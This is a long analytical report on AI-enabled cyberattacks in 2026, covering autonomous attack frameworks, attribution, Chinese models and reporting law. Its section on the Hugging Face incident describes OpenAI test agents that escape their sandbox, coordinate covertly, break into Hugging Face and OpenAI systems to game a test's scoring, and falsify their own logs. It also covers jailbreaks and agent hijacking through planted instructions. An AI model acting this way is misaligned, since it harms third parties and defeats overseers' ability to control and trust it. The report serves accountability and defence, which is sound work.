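It is also unclear how well the system worked. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst on Google's team, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first attacker the team had seen automate everything from finding the flaw to gaining access to organisations. That implies at least some successful break-ins, but *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many. The stolen data does not show whether the system worked, because the owner could have taken it with guessed passwords. A note in a configuration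 file calls the system a "pilot", so the owner may have regarded it as a trial.

Such a system may not succeed often. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, repaired two flaws. Hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. A system like exploit_agent has an advantage over people who only post code online, because it runs its attacks and could learn from the failures. But Google has published no success rate for it.

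The only evidence about the owner is Russian-language comments in the code. One is an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models in the configuration file rather than in a chat. This is an odd thing for a hacker to write in private notes, and it resembles the advice coding assistants give to users who might otherwise paste a password into the conversation. If a model did write the comment, the Russian would still suggest a Russian-speaking user, because models usually answer in the language of the request. Information Age reports only that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it, or both.

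The motive is uncertain too. Matthews refers to criminals, and the attackers deleted rivals' webshells, which fits a criminal motive because a hijacked server is worth more to a criminal who doesn't have to share it. But media and education websites could also interest a state. Neither Matthews nor Otto mentions a victim that noticed the attacks, or a French agency that knew of them before Google did.

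Google's assessment of autonomous attacks changed quickly during 2026. In April, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Google's view that fully agentic mass attacks were not yet widespread. In September, Google had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets. In November, Google announced that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived.

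The November finding is consistent with the September one. exploit_agent starts from a published patch, so the software's maker already knows about the flaw, and the "discovery" Google describes is working out what someone else has found. Organisations can protect themselves by installing the update quickly, which would not be possible against a system that found zero-days by itself.

### Thousands of credentials in six hours

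Google's report of 8 September describes an attacker who broke into the rented cloud computers that ran an organisation's services in the second quarter of 2026, then used them to steal thousands of login credentials from third parties. Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign to a suspected financially motivated actor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

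Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours after the first break-in. A year earlier, building the framework had been the most laborious part of GTG-1002's campaign. An attacker can evidently now build a useful framework within hours, although the new one had a simpler job, so the two are not directly comparable.

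The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for the agents. Text files set out the steps for the scanning and the theft. CyberInsider reports that the agents managed the scans, fixed errors and switched between network addresses without continuous human input.

The playbooks make it hard to judge how autonomous the agents were. Somebody had planned the attack in advance, perhaps with the chatbot's help, and the agents may have decided little beyond how to deal with problems. That is still more than an ordinary script can do, because a script tends to stop or carry on uselessly when something unforeseen happens. But it is less than knaithe's agent did when it abandoned one target and picked another. The phrase "without continuous human input" also does not rule out occasional human orders.

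The public explanation of how Mandiant reconstructed the campaign has little detail, and CyberInsider does not separate Mandiant's evidence in this case from Google's other sources. The best evidence was probably in the victim's cloud, where the attacker ran the framework. The playbooks and the records of when each program started may have survived there, on machines that the victim could let investigators examine. This would explain how Google could describe the agents' instructions and state how long the campaign took.

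Using the victim's cloud also helped the attacker hide. The third parties saw traffic from a legitimate organisation's addresses, so an official tracing the theft back from a third party would have reached another victim.

The figure of thousands refers to credentials, not victims, and some of those credentials may have been out of date. On another exposed server, Google found a platform called Recon that could sort more than 23,800 stolen secrets and check which were still valid. The secrets included credentials for cloud and AI services, and the server's folders contained components of OpenClaw.

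The September report also covers TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals credentials through tampered software packages. A similar motive and similar loot are weak evidence that TeamPCP also carried out the six-hour theft. Google analyst John Hultquist saw the theft as a sign of what other criminals would do, predicting in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that they would "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

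### Firewalls, stolen records and a zero-day

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control the traffic entering and leaving a network, in over 55 countries. Amazon's security team, which reported the campaign in February, found that the attacker got in through weak passwords and login pages that anyone could reach from the internet, without exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. Amazon thought the motive was money. In several networks, the attacker copied databases of logins and targeted backup systems, which ransomware gangs often disable before demanding payment.

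An anonymous researcher who writes the blog Cyber and Ramen examined files from the attacker's server. The attacker had used DeepSeek to turn scan results into attack plans and Claude's coding agent to assess weaknesses during the intrusions. The attacker had also set up the agent to run some hacking tools without asking for approval each time. A person still ran the campaign, and Amazon noticed that the attacker tended to give up on well-defended networks and move to easier ones. AI seems to have helped this attacker reach many more victims without making the attacks much more sophisticated.

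The same server was already exposed in December 2025, when it held a copy of HexStrike AI, an open-source attack framework. A government searching for such servers could therefore have found signs of preparation some weeks before the break-ins Amazon reported.

Gambit Security, the firm that recovered an attacker's instructions and project files for Claude Code, reported in February 2026 that one unidentified person had used Claude to take about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. Claude suggested which systems to attack next and which logins to use, but the attacker kept prompting it, so the attack was far from unattended. The attacker's motive is unclear. Of the reported victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had not identified a breach, and the state of Jalisco denied having suffered one. Either may have missed a break-in or may not want to admit one.

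The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that an attacker known as CyberXero also used Claude Code, in a campaign against Ukraine. The attacker got into 429 WordPress administration panels and took the records from four organisations. The article calls the campaign "Claude Code-assisted", which is a weaker claim than calling it autonomous. The motive could be political, since the victims are Ukrainian, or financial, since criminals can sell personal records.

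A larger campaign in August 2026 targeted organisations that used PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers. Information Age reported that the attackers had language models test known flaws and compile lists of targets, and then attacked hundreds of organisations. The number they successfully broke into may be much lower.

The zero-day that Google attributed to AI in May 2026 is a different kind of case because the concern was the flaw, not an unattended attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) presented it as part of a shift from early experiments to using AI on an "industrial scale". The flaw was in a popular open-source system administration tool that Google did not name. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* explains that the flaw let an attacker get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password.

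The program's developers had written a mistaken assumption about whom to trust into its code. Conventional scanning tools often miss such flaws because the program doesn't crash or behave in an obviously faulty way. A language model can detect that one part of the code contradicts the purpose of another. This makes Google's judgement about AI more plausible, though a skilled person could have found the flaw the same way.

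The criminals planned to use the attack widely, presumably for money. Google did not confirm any damage, and wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery "may have prevented" the mass attack. No victim is known to have noticed the danger before Google did. AI helped prepare the attack, but there is no evidence that it would also have run it.

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well explain part of the rise. But the count includes zero-days that people found and exploited without AI, and better detection could also raise it.

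### Why AI makes attribution harder

Investigators rarely identify an attacker from a single intrusion. They usually group intrusions that share code, servers or working habits, and then look for clues to who is behind the group. A careless login in one attack can expose the people behind twenty others, if investigators have grouped the attacks correctly. AI makes the grouping less reliable because unrelated attackers use the same public tools, and because an attacker can replace custom tools much more easily.

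CyberStrikeAI is a shared tool that anyone can download, so its presence in an attack does not show whether the attackers wanted money or intelligence. TrendAI's October 2026 analysis covered attacks on targets in Japan in which the tool divided the work among 44 AI agents. The number of agents reflects the tool's design and does not measure the damage.

The security firm Team Cymru had found the same tool on a server linked to the FortiGate campaign. The tool's developer is based in China, while the FortiGate attacker spoke Russian and used both a Chinese and an American AI model. An investigator who assumed the attacker came from the same country as the tool would have blamed China.

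Other tools have spread just as widely. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source framework that companies use to test their own defences. Markovic reports that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, government bodies, defence firms, hospitals and energy companies, among others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had given advice on defending against it two weeks before the FBI's warning. The US government therefore knows that ARTEX attacks are happening and which industries they affect. But Google has seen both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experiment with frameworks of this kind, so finding one on a victim's network does little to show which kind of attacker put it there.

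The most detailed evidence that attackers can change their own tools with less effort comes from an espionage group. In August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described SilkParasite, which targeted governments in Central Asia, including those of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Bitdefender linked it to China with medium confidence. Uren (2026) explains why the findings matter for attribution in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*.

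SilkParasite had seven families of remote access tools, programs that let an attacker control a computer from elsewhere, and five were new to researchers. The group wrote the tools in several programming languages and varied how they communicated with their controllers, including through Google Drive. It also changed its servers, encryption material and file names between attacks, so an investigator who had found one tool could not simply search other networks for the same file or address.

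A well-run espionage group could do all of this without AI, but it would need many hours of programming. Bitdefender found signs, such as leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, that SilkParasite had used AI for some of the work. Two of the tools, GoginRAT and NomadRAT, had the same overall design, although one was written in Go and the other in C++. Bitdefender suspects that the group wrote a single specification and had AI write a program from it in each language. It admits that this is not conclusive, and a human team could also have worked from one design.

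None of this makes SilkParasite's attacks autonomous. People could have carried out every intrusion by hand with tools that AI had helped to write.

Uren expects grouping attacks to become "a lot harder". He also argues that public exposure harms such a group less than it used to. Bitdefender published the technical traces of the seven tools. That would once have set the group back significantly, but with AI the group can probably build replacements fairly quickly.

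The same case also shows the limits of his argument. Bitdefender did connect all seven tools to one group, and the shared design of GoginRAT and NomadRAT is itself a clue that links them. If AI makes a program's surface features easy to change, investigators can pay more attention to what changes less, such as the underlying design, the choice of victims and how an attacker works inside a network. This takes more skill than comparing files, and probably more time.

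*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. This agrees with Google's finding that the new frameworks are noisy. From such traces, a defender can tell that an agent was at work and perhaps which framework it used. The traces are less helpful for identifying the operator, because unrelated operators using the same framework and model may leave nearly identical ones.

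AI companies' billing records might still identify the owner of exploit_agent, unless the access keys were stolen. Criminals resell stolen access to AI services. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and up to $1 million in total in the worst cases.

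## OpenAI's own agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's records did reveal who was behind an attack, because OpenAI had both developed and operated the agents involved. The company was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. People at OpenAI had set up the test, told the agents to attack practice software and left out safeguards that the company's public products have. Nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, the two companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's.

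### What Hugging Face could tell

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system drove "end to end". The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

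The scale and pattern of the attack suggested an agent. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* mentions thousands of actions, many short-lived virtual computers and a control system that kept moving between public services. Hugging Face could not determine which language model the attackers had used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. Neither description really fits a model that only its developer could use. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the breach only to "an AI agent framework".

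Hugging Face's investigation did turn up a clue pointing to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's later technical report, it was the network name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI did not say when Hugging Face noticed the name or understood what it meant. The name would not have proved that OpenAI was responsible, because an outside attacker could have hijacked an OpenAI server, much as the thief in Google's six-hour credential case worked from a victim's cloud.

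### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI had signs of trouble for weeks before the attack. The table shows what the agents did alongside what people knew at the time. Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left notes for one another | A team at OpenAI saw instances of both |
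| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on an internal OpenAI service | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI did not |
| 13–18 July | Turned to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
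| 19–21 July | Took over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it went public two days later |

Some people at OpenAI therefore knew in late May that agents were getting online, and its security staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. The company first linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July. It had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier as a worried customer.

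OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. Yet the technical report says responders had already linked the June alert to agents using an improvised message board. That information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

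The attribution is much stronger here than in any case where researchers had to rely on language or working hours. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same account.

California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, described the discovery differently. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report begins with its own alert on 19 July, although the company needed Hugging Face's help to connect the alert to the attack the next day. No outsider has published a check of either account. In both, OpenAI recognised its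 agents' role only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI told the maker of the internal service about a security flaw on 6 July. It told Hugging Face about the agents on 20 July and the public on 21 July. In its account of the response, OpenAI also names the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, but no government agency. It may have informed one privately, but nothing in the published account shows that any government knew before the public did.

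The public learned the details in stages. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack came from its publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, correcting the impression that a release was near. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. According to Fortune (2026), this update had seven bullet points, while Hugging Face's report, to which OpenAI had contributed, was 23 pages long.

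The July statements left out the warnings from May and June. OpenAI described some of the earlier activity at Black Hat, a security conference, and published a full timeline on 26 August. An official who had only the July statements would have known about a sudden escape during a test, but not that staff had seen it developing for weeks.

### METR's investigation

The fullest account of how the agents behaved comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

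The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they went. METR could therefore read why an agent had decided to attack Hugging Face's servers, while Hugging Face could see only what had happened to them. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Few people outside a developer have had such material on a real attack.

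OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one particular flaw to break into practice software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board and that about 700 of those later joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

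The agents assigned work to one another. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments. OpenAI's August account describes another agent that hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

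METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had already found the correct answers by a shortcut, but they assumed the scoring program would check their method. They were looking for data on Hugging Face that would show them how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone.

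This differs from OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Both explanations involve cheating, and OpenAI agrees in its August account that most of the agents already had the right answer. But the change matters for anyone trying to infer motives from stolen files, because the agents copied private data from cybersecurity tests, which would have looked like ordinary theft of answers or research to an investigator who could not read their reasoning.

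### How far METR's account can be trusted

OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so METR cannot confirm when OpenAI knew about it. METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it let METR quote at most thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the deletions it marks. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and deletions, but it stands by its findings.

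People could not read all the records in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but are not confident they would have noticed.

In at least 96 of the records, or about 7%, agents had also faked parts of the log so that it listed one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scoring program and not a human investigator, but METR cannot rule out subtler ones. Provider logs are less reliable as evidence when agents can falsify their own logs.

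None of this casts much doubt on the main findings. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are approximate, but METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that its records contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The finding about motive is less certain because it relies on a model's summaries of other models' reasoning.

### The attack on OpenAI itself

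OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also broken into its own systems. On 19 July some of them gained full control of a machine in the company's research network and then moved to other machines. In a separate test run, agents built on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model.

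These agents took over a research cluster and gained access to systems that store OpenAI's passwords and keys. They also changed network settings, which may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

This activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert on 19 July. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done, unless Hugging Face had recognised the server name first. The second group of agents also makes it harder to say who ran the attack, because they continued other agents' work with a different model and no person had asked them to.

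OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning and flag misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI already knew what the monitors needed to find when it made this claim. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

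### An unreleased model

Outsiders could not have tested the main model in advance, because only a small number of OpenAI's employees used it. Britain's AISI had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model played a minor part in the attack. Even METR could not run the main model during its investigation, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the break-in the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use. It argues that governments need more information about such models, because developers will probably be the first to use their most capable systems and may run them with fewer safeguards. The reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not cover this incident.

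The lack of safeguards also limits what the case shows about public products. OpenAI later found in its own test that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That result is consistent with the company having left out protections to measure what the models could do.

The case shows what an attacker with such a model could attempt. The agents found and exploited zero-days in Hugging Face's systems. Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets. OpenAI's agents had done so two months earlier, so Google's statement was true only of attacks that people intended.

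### California's lawsuit

State officials have had trouble getting more information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that the state was joining a 15-state coalition with questions for the company. It says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although OpenAI never made the main model available to the public.

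California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He wants a court to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from that conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). The state has yet to prove its allegations.

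According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The incidents were not necessarily all cyberattacks, because an agent can escape its limits without breaking into anyone's systems. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. But the complaint alleges that its agents also attacked or entered other outside systems without permission, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

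California says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, even after issuing subpoenas, but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face break-in than most companies publish about an attack, but those reports do not give the state the detailed information it says it lacks on the other incidents.

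Some evidence supports Pusateri's claim that other developers have the same problem. The Decoder reported in July that, according to METR, Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat. METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR's Hugging Face report also cites an AISI account of unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing, in connection with message boards that other companies' agents had improvised. However, escaping a test or sharing notes is much less serious than breaking into another company, and these accounts from METR and The Decoder don't describe a second attack like the one on Hugging Face.

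## Chinese models and secret state programmes

OpenAI's records eventually linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, and American officials knew which company to ask for more information. If an attacker in China runs a Chinese model, other governments may have no records to examine. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating Chinese models and concluded that much of the models' use is hard to track, even inside the United States. Both committees have Republican chairmen who want to restrict these models, but the way the technology works supports this conclusion.

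### Where the records end up

What a government can learn depends on how the attacker reaches the model.

| Route to the model | Who has records | Which government can demand them |
|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model and self-host it | Only the attacker | None, unless it seizes or hacks the attacker's machines |
| Use a Chinese company's service | The company, usually in China | China's |
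| Reach a Western model through a reseller | The developer has the requests, and the reseller knows the customer | A Western government can demand the requests but perhaps not the customer's name |

Outsiders can see the least when users host models themselves. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes Chinese military purchasing notices that the two committees collected. In May 2026, the military asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, which would run on an internal network without internet access. On such a network, even Alibaba and DeepSeek could not tell what the military was using their models for.

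As the House Homeland Security Committee points out, anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar model name in an attacker's files may therefore not know which company trained it. However, many people who use open-weight models do not run them on their own computers. Cloud companies rent out access to Chinese models, and some keep their logs in the United States or Europe.

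If the attacker uses a Chinese company's own service, as knaithe did with DeepSeek's, the records probably exist but foreigners have little chance of getting them. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give foreign police or courts data stored in China unless Chinese officials approve. Egan and Nie write that the US government cannot cooperate with Chinese developers in the way it does with American ones. But Alibaba has data centres abroad, so other governments may be able to demand some of its logs.

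When a hacker uses a reseller, the Western developer can still see the requests, but they come from the reseller's account and may be mixed with those of many other customers. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Copying a model is a different offence from hacking, but hackers could use the same networks. Knaithe reached Claude Code and Codex through a proxy service. Nobody has published an estimate of how many hackers use such services, and the method makes them hard to count.

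In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese attack tool and a DeepSeek model. Investigators can't tell from the model's name alone whether the attacker used DeepSeek's service or self-hosted the model. If the attacker used the service, a company in China may have a record of every step, but if the attacker self-hosted the model, South Korean investigators have to rely on forensics and whatever the attacker left exposed.

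### What the Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) do not appear to publish threat reports like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. There is no public list of hackers they have banned, or public evidence of how hard they look for them.

Chinese developers publish what their models can do. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that its GLM-5.3 model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. For the previous version, Zhipu published no results of its own on safeguards or on how well the model's agents resist attack, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models.

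As with xAI, the lack of threat reports does not prove that these companies ignore misuse. A Chinese company may also stay silent because reporting attacks on foreign governments could embarrass its own government.

### What Chinese companies must tell Beijing

Under the two Chinese rules often cited as evidence that Beijing knows more than other governments, an AI developer does not have to report that a hacker has used its model.

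The older rule, known as the "48-hour rule", covers software flaws. Since September 2021, it has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. It only encourages outsiders who find a flaw to report it, but it forbids them to pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

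The rule could still give Beijing an advantage as AI models find more flaws. If Zhipu told a Chinese software maker about one of the 2,436 flaws, the maker would have had two days to inform the ministry. Zhipu had no such deadline for flaws in other companies' products. SC Media does not report whom Zhipu told. If Zhipu gave the government the whole list of flaws before software makers fixed them, Beijing would have known about weaknesses in systems used around the world. There is no public evidence that this happened.

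The newer rule covers incidents and took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other organisations have four. They must include what they know about the cause and any leads on the attacker. This gives Beijing quick reports of serious attacks on Chinese systems, but it is the victim who has to report. DeepSeek would not have to report under this rule that a customer had attacked somebody else, and knaithe's failed probes of n8n systems in China would be unlikely to count as a serious incident.

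China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. A company that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must act against the customer, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. If DeepSeek noticed what knaithe's agent was doing, this rule probably applied. But the rule sets no deadline, and companies have to report only the illegal activity they notice.

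Beijing therefore has more legal power than Washington to learn how hackers use Chinese services. There is little evidence that it uses this power against hackers or to help its own. The two House committees reported that people associated with a bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include cyber espionage. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not describe the conversations. The visitors may have wanted information about users, but they may equally have come to discuss buying a model, since the military had sought Zhipu's models for an office network as early as October 2024.

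Beijing, like Washington, cannot see what a hacker in Europe does with a self-hosted copy of Qwen. Alibaba does not receive queries sent to self-hosted models, such as the customised Qwen models that Airbnb told the committees it runs on servers in the United States. Beijing could see more, though Washington could not, if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models as downloads and foreigners had to use them through Chinese services. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

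### The "12 times" figure

Governments that cannot see how people use a Chinese model can still test what it does. One test result has become widely known in a misleading form. To show how prone DeepSeek's models are to "malicious use and jailbreaking by bad actors", Egan and Nie wrote that its R1-0528 model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from a September 2025 CAISI evaluation and does not measure either of these.

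NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions "designed to derail them from user tasks". In this kind of attack, called agent hijacking, a third party hides instructions in something the agent reads while working for an innocent user. CAISI gives emails, websites and code repositories as examples. A typical test combines an ordinary task from the user with a planted one, such as CAISI's instruction to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. Hijacked agents sent the phishing emails and stole the passwords that Egan and Nie mentioned, all in a simulation.

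The figure therefore describes a danger to people who use DeepSeek's agents. An agent that is easy to hijack is a liability for a hacker too, because a defender could plant instructions on a server for the intruding agent to stop or to attack something harmless.

Another figure from the same evaluation does support Egan and Nie. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. By coincidence, this ratio is also about 12 to 1. Egan and Nie's conclusion about DeepSeek holds, although these requests did not test complete cyberattacks.

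Neither figure can be generalised to all Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved writing attack code without a stated malicious purpose. GTG-1002 had similarly got past Claude's safeguards without stating a malicious purpose.

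### How capable the models are

CAISI has tested several newer models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026). It worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On 17 September it published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the British institute tested a newer Kimi model in December.

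| Model, date of test or report in 2026 | Hacking ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Solved an estimated 32% of difficult hacking puzzles, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Outside the evaluation |
| GLM-5.2, July | About equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Refused none of ten attack-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3, July | Completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts | Did not prevent attacks |
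| GLM-5.3, September | The most capable open-weight model at hacking that CAISI had seen | Failed in 64–100% of cases in Anthropic's tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | Completed an attack on a newer network in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Refused no tasks |

The GLM-5.3 safeguard figures come from Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, one of Zhipu's competitors. They used simple techniques to get past the safeguards and report that the same techniques failed against Claude. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an openly available model.

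Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones range from about four to eight months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, though that figure covers science and mathematics as well as hacking. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the gap had looked more like two months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate for hacking alone on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The British institute estimates a gap of four to seven months for the best open-weight models generally.

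The House Homeland Security Committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Its example is GLM-5.3, which Anthropic compared to one of its own models, announced five months earlier, so the lag in this example is only a month shorter. It matters more that models have become good enough for a lag of a few months to be dangerous.

For an attacker, Chinese models probably lag behind American ones by less than the tests suggest. CAISI compares abilities with the American companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that it can measure the most the models can do. An ordinary hacker cannot switch those safeguards off, so the choice is between a strong American model that may refuse or report the work and a slightly weaker Chinese one that does neither.

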